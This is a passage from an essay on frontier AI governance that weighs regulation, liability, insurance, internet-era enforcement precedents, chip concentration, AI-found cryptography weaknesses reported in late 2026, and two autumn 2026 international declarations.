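Both answers have some force, but the threat of regulation has a free-rider problem. New regulation would fall on every developer, including the careful ones, so a developer that rushes bears only part of the penalty it brings on. Mueller and Yoo also count hostility to the administrative state in the United States as a reason to rely less on regulators, but that hostility makes the threat less believable. A backlash requires the public to notice the difference, and people are much less likely to notice a test that a laboratory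 skipped before release than a hiring tool that discriminates.

The second-best argument still holds in a narrower form. If a regulator can't detect skipped tests either, it would need enormous fines to deter them, and might do no better than a good private standard. Voluntary practice can also inform later law, and GovAI observes that company frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Parts of the system are therefore no longer purely voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the new requirements in California and the EU.

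### Buyers, insurers and courts

A penalty could also come from buyers. If they refused untested models and a developer that rushed lost more than 1 in sales, testing would be more profitable. Governments are large buyers, and Mengesha suggests making eligibility for public contracts depend on the quality of a developer's emergency plans. Private buyers have a narrower interest. A hospital will pay for a model that gives its own doctors reliable answers, but has little reason to pay extra for one that is harder for a stranger to misuse. Buyers also have no say over a model that a developer uses only internally.

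Insurers could charge a developer less if it tested, provided they could estimate how much testing reduces the risk. They can do this for common accidents with a record of past claims, but it is much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened and might cost more than any insurer could pay. Mengesha also proposes bonds, which a developer would forfeit if it failed to act when one of its declared triggers occurred. The developer puts up the money beforehand, so there is no risk that it can't pay afterwards. The same calculation about detection still applies, though. If the chance of losing the bond is one in ten, the bond has to exceed 10.

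Courts already give developers some incentive to be careful. Mueller and Yoo point out that a company whose carelessly built AI system injures someone can face a negligence or product liability claim, and that following a recognised standard may help it show that it acted reasonably. They acknowledge that existing law fits AI imperfectly and adapts slowly. Liability is also a weak deterrent against rare disasters. Suppose skipping a test leads to harm one time in twenty, and victims can prove the connection one time in five. The chance of paying is then 1%, so damages would have to exceed 100 to deter a developer that gains 1 by rushing, which is more than a company that earns 4 could pay.

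The United States can also punish false promises. Mueller and Yoo note that the Federal Trade Commission may act against companies that deceive the public, which could include those that falsely claim to follow a standard. This makes specific promises more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. Buyers, insurers and courts could all hold developers to their promises more effectively if someone could establish whether a developer had run a promised test. It remains unclear who could verify the testing or punish violations.

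### The goal the internet had

In *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis, a former senior director at the Internet Society, traces the difficulty of governing AI to a lack of common purpose. He argues that democracies and autocracies fought over privacy and censorship on the internet, but both wanted networks to be able to connect. Standards and institutions grew up around that goal of interoperability. AI has no such shared goal, he writes, because governments disagree about whether it is mainly a source of growth, a strategic weapon or a commercial platform, and so can't agree on whether to speed it up or restrain it.

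Komaitis wrote this after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. By his account, the United States and China attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments. Governments kept companies and civil society groups in a consultative role. Many delegates from developing countries cared most about computing power, training and a share of the economic gains. Komaitis observes that for much of the world, exclusion is a more immediate worry than the theoretical existential risks of frontier models. He still considers the meeting a milestone because such a conversation would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

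Komaitis is right about the disagreement, but the shared goal probably explains less of the internet's success than he suggests. Connecting served each network's own interest, so nobody had to care about that goal to follow the standards. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared goal would change little because both developers already agree that it would be better if both tested.

A common purpose could do more in an assurance game, and avoiding catastrophe is an obvious candidate. A developer that came to believe *q* was 0.2 instead of 0.05 would no longer want to rush alone. But a country that fears being left behind more than it fears a disaster would have reason to resist any rule that slowed it down. Even developers that fully shared the goal would each need a way to know that the others were testing.

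## Dangerous capabilities, concentrated compute and the case for enforcement

The seriousness of skipping a safety test depends on what the developer's model can do, and to whom. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It identifies a key difference between the internet and AI, which is that the internet began without overt risks to human safety or national security, whereas people have worried about both since the beginnings of AI.

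He concludes that an internet model might suit AI if AI poses minimal risks. If AI threatens broad harm, takes large resources to build and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor, he would borrow from nuclear governance instead. He also suspects that an international AI race may be the greatest source of danger, and says that supporters of an internet model would need to explain how it would handle such a race.

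Vermeer classes the internet as dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses, often civilian and military. Critics of the internet model often add that AI is dual-use, but because the internet is too, this can't explain why the internet managed with so little enforcement. The critics' case has to rest on how large the harm from AI could be and who would bear it.

### When one violator is enough

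In the earlier example of ten networks sharing a protocol, a network that leaves loses 5, while each of the other nine loses only 1 and can carry on without it. Breaking a routing rule can do more damage. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally announced to the rest of the internet that it was the route to YouTube. People in much of the world outside Pakistan lost access to the site for about two hours, until engineers at YouTube and other operators restored it by correcting the routes.

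Some harms from frontier AI would be much harder to undo. If a developer published the weights of a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, nobody could recall the copies, and other developers' precautions with their own models would not protect anyone from that one.

Suppose that each of ten careless developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 18%. If nine of them become careful enough to pose no risk, the chance falls to 2%. That is a large improvement, so voluntary rules that most developers follow are well worth having. But if the tenth stays careless for twenty years, the chance of a catastrophe over that time is about 33%.

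Vermeer's history of genetic engineering includes a much smaller case of this kind. In the 1970s, scientists around the world observed a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies from gene-edited embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations. Other researchers knew and did not stop him. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, but the sentence could not undo what he had done. Vermeer credits the moratorium's success partly to a small community that agreed on the risks, and saw no such agreement about AI.

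He also observed in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war. Events in late 2026 made one danger more specific, though so far it falls well short of a catastrophe.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published its AI's mathematical results on lattice-based cryptography, one of the main ways to protect data against future quantum computers. The results included a quantum attack on certain lattice systems. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any system now in use.

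In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's newer post-quantum standards. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had called for a faster move to post-quantum standards. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that eight technology companies backed the call.

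VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration privately asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement, but they promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

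If two companies guard a method of attack but a careless third publishes it or lets it be stolen, everyone who still relies on the weakened cryptography is exposed. Replacing that cryptography resembles the move to IPv6, because no one can order every operator to upgrade at once. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline for upgrading forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer.

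Goldwasser welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but she opposes slowing the research. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived serious attempts to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her point.

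Her argument is strongest where defenders have a better alternative to switch to. Replacement standards already exist for much of the threatened cryptography, so an early warning is useful. Discovering early how to make a new pathogen would help defenders much less if a vaccine took years to develop.

The NSA's history also supports her caution. Vermeer recounts that in the 1970s the agency failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. It then warned the organisers of a symposium that they would break arms-export rules, and Congress held hearings. Later export controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but motivated users obtained it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign ones. The weaker "export-grade" versions also left security flaws that lasted for decades. Vermeer concludes that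 governments struggle to control knowledge and software. In 2026, the NSA at least knew which companies to ask, since the discoveries came from a few with enormous computing resources.

### Few developers and few chip makers

Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) writes in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that a small number of companies control much of the capital, expertise and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). The supply of chips is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines sold only by ASML in the Netherlands.

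This concentration should make enforcement easier. Inspectors would have to check a handful of developers and their largest data centres, whereas the internet has tens of thousands of networks. Chips may also be a chokepoint, a resource that many need and whose few controllers can attach conditions to its use. Nuclear non-proliferation worked in a similar way. Vermeer explains that it came to focus on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems because those are easier to monitor than knowledge.

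But a few powerful companies can also resist regulation. Komaitis warns that governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. A developer that has just warned the government about its own codes is a valuable partner and can argue that strict limits would hand its lead to another country.

Chip controls also have limits. Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so withholding chips does little about a model whose weights are already public. Vermeer adds that if developers can eventually build dangerous models on general-purpose hardware, controlling physical equipment may not work at all. The United States and its allies can also restrict other countries' access to chips much more easily than those countries can restrict American access, which makes chip controls a stronger means of enforcing American policy than of enforcing a common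 rule.

The US government has already overruled a developer. It ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release in June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Other countries have little say in these decisions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an administration that prefers bilateral partnerships to inclusive, multilateral decisions on AI.

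### How the internet enforces some of its rules

Parts of the internet have enforcement as well. ICANN's remit is narrow, but a registrar can't sell names in .com without ICANN accreditation. In 2008, ICANN ended its contract with EstDomains, a registrar run from Estonia that security researchers had linked to spam and malware. ICANN's stated reason was instead that an Estonian court had convicted the company's president of fraud, which was grounds for termination under the contract. Another registrar took over roughly 280,000 names.

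Browser makers have a similar power without any contract with the websites they affect. A browser normally accepts an encrypted connection only if a company it trusts, called a certificate authority, has vouched for the website's identity. In the summer of 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in but did not warn the browser makers. When the false Google certificate came to light at the end of August, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and the company went bankrupt in September.

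This is the internet's best precedent for enforcing AI safety rules. A few private companies acted quickly across borders without a treaty, and other certificate authorities had good reason to take notice. Cloud providers and chip makers could similarly refuse to serve a developer that skipped its tests.

They would have less reason to do it, however. The browser makers protected their own users and lost almost nothing by dropping DigiNotar, whereas a chip maker would lose one of its largest customers. The penalty would also be less effective, because a model works just as well on another supplier's chips, while a certificate is worthless once browsers reject it.

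False certificates are also easier to detect than skipped tests. Since 2018, Chrome has required certificate authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where website owners can spot any they didn't request. No public log shows which models a developer is training or how it uses them internally.

### Milton Mueller's objections

Milton Mueller, the historian of ICANN, doubts that AI is a separate thing to govern. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that the term is a loose label for many applications of computing, and that every problem people attribute to AI arose earlier with computers and the internet. "Governing AI" would then mean controlling data, semiconductors, cloud services, software and networks all at once. He warns of harm to free expression and competition, and of "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on those who propose them.

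Mueller also rejects the premise of catastrophe. *The Myth of AGI* attributes doom scenarios to three related fallacies about artificial general intelligence. The research group he directs, the Internet Governance Project, made a simpler argument in June 2026, after Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause frontier development. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that AI had spread widely in the three years since an earlier open letter asked for a pause, "yet humans are still around".

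Three years without a disaster are weak evidence against a rare one. If the risk were 2% a year, the chance of getting through three years without one would still be 94%. In the cryptography case, a tool that finds flaws faster than people can repair them would be dangerous enough, even without artificial general intelligence or a machine escaping human control.

His point about definitions is a stronger objection to broad laws on "AI" than to rules for frontier developers. A government can set conditions for the few companies that train the most capable models without defining what separates AI from ordinary software.

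The warning about power is much harder to answer. If VandeHei's account is right, an intelligence agency already influences which models reach the public, and outsiders can't see its reasons. ICANN publishes its bylaws and contracts, and DotConnectAfrica won a ruling that ICANN's board had broken the bylaws. An enforcer of AI rules would need at least as much accountability, with published criteria and a way to appeal. Some evidence would have to stay secret, such as the details of an attack on encryption, but an independent judge or panel could review it.

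### A network of national evaluators

Komaitis would build expertise in many countries before creating any central authority. He doesn't want to recreate the IETF or ICANN, because AI's architecture is far more concentrated than the internet's. His model comes from internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the internet. The response was uncoordinated, and the CERT Coordination Center was set up afterwards. Separate response teams formed around different networks and countries, and the center did not become a global authority. Since 1990 a forum called FIRST has helped the teams share information.

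National institutes would similarly test AI models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. Common standards would make an evaluation in London comparable with one in Nairobi, and accreditation would show which institutes could safely handle frontier systems. Komaitis argues that local evaluators would also notice problems with languages or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley might miss. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) likewise prefer distributed governance to consolidation, arguing that only a network can keep up with the pace of AI.

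Such a network would help with verification (checking whether a party is keeping to a rule). It could therefore give developers in an assurance game the evidence they need about their rivals. It would also make governments less reliant on the companies' own accounts.

But a developer might refuse to let the evaluators see a new model. The network could publicise the refusal, and its members could test the model once it was on sale. If enough governments required a certificate from an accredited institute before a model could be sold, a developer that refused would lose those markets. Komaitis's view allows for this, since he expects governments to set rules and hold companies accountable. Governments would then impose the penalty, and it would have little effect on a developer that used the model only internally and had the support of its home government. FIRST hasn't faced quite this problem,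 because an organisation under attack usually wants help.

### Two declarations without sanctions

Governments twice tried to make common commitments in the autumn of 2026. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the first attempt on 21 September, and *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 initial signatories. French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the second, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Companies also signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

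| | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies' safety protocols should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Verification | UN members should explore an institution able to "enable verification" | Signatories commit to national oversight and third-party evaluation, with no new inspection body |
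| Sanctions | None | None |

The Finnish-Norwegian call is firmer on testing, but companies would write the "mandatory" testing into their own protocols, and the signatories did not promise to make it law. They asked for evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They proposed only to explore the international institution.

The Paris Call has weaker language on testing but more detail elsewhere. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers will maintain ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Policymakers accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, which could eventually expose developers to compensation claims.

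The French government's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits it.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the Paris Call declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak to compel compliance. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to comply with standards under the oversight of national authorities, but their own government has made no commitment under the declaration to set or enforce those standards.
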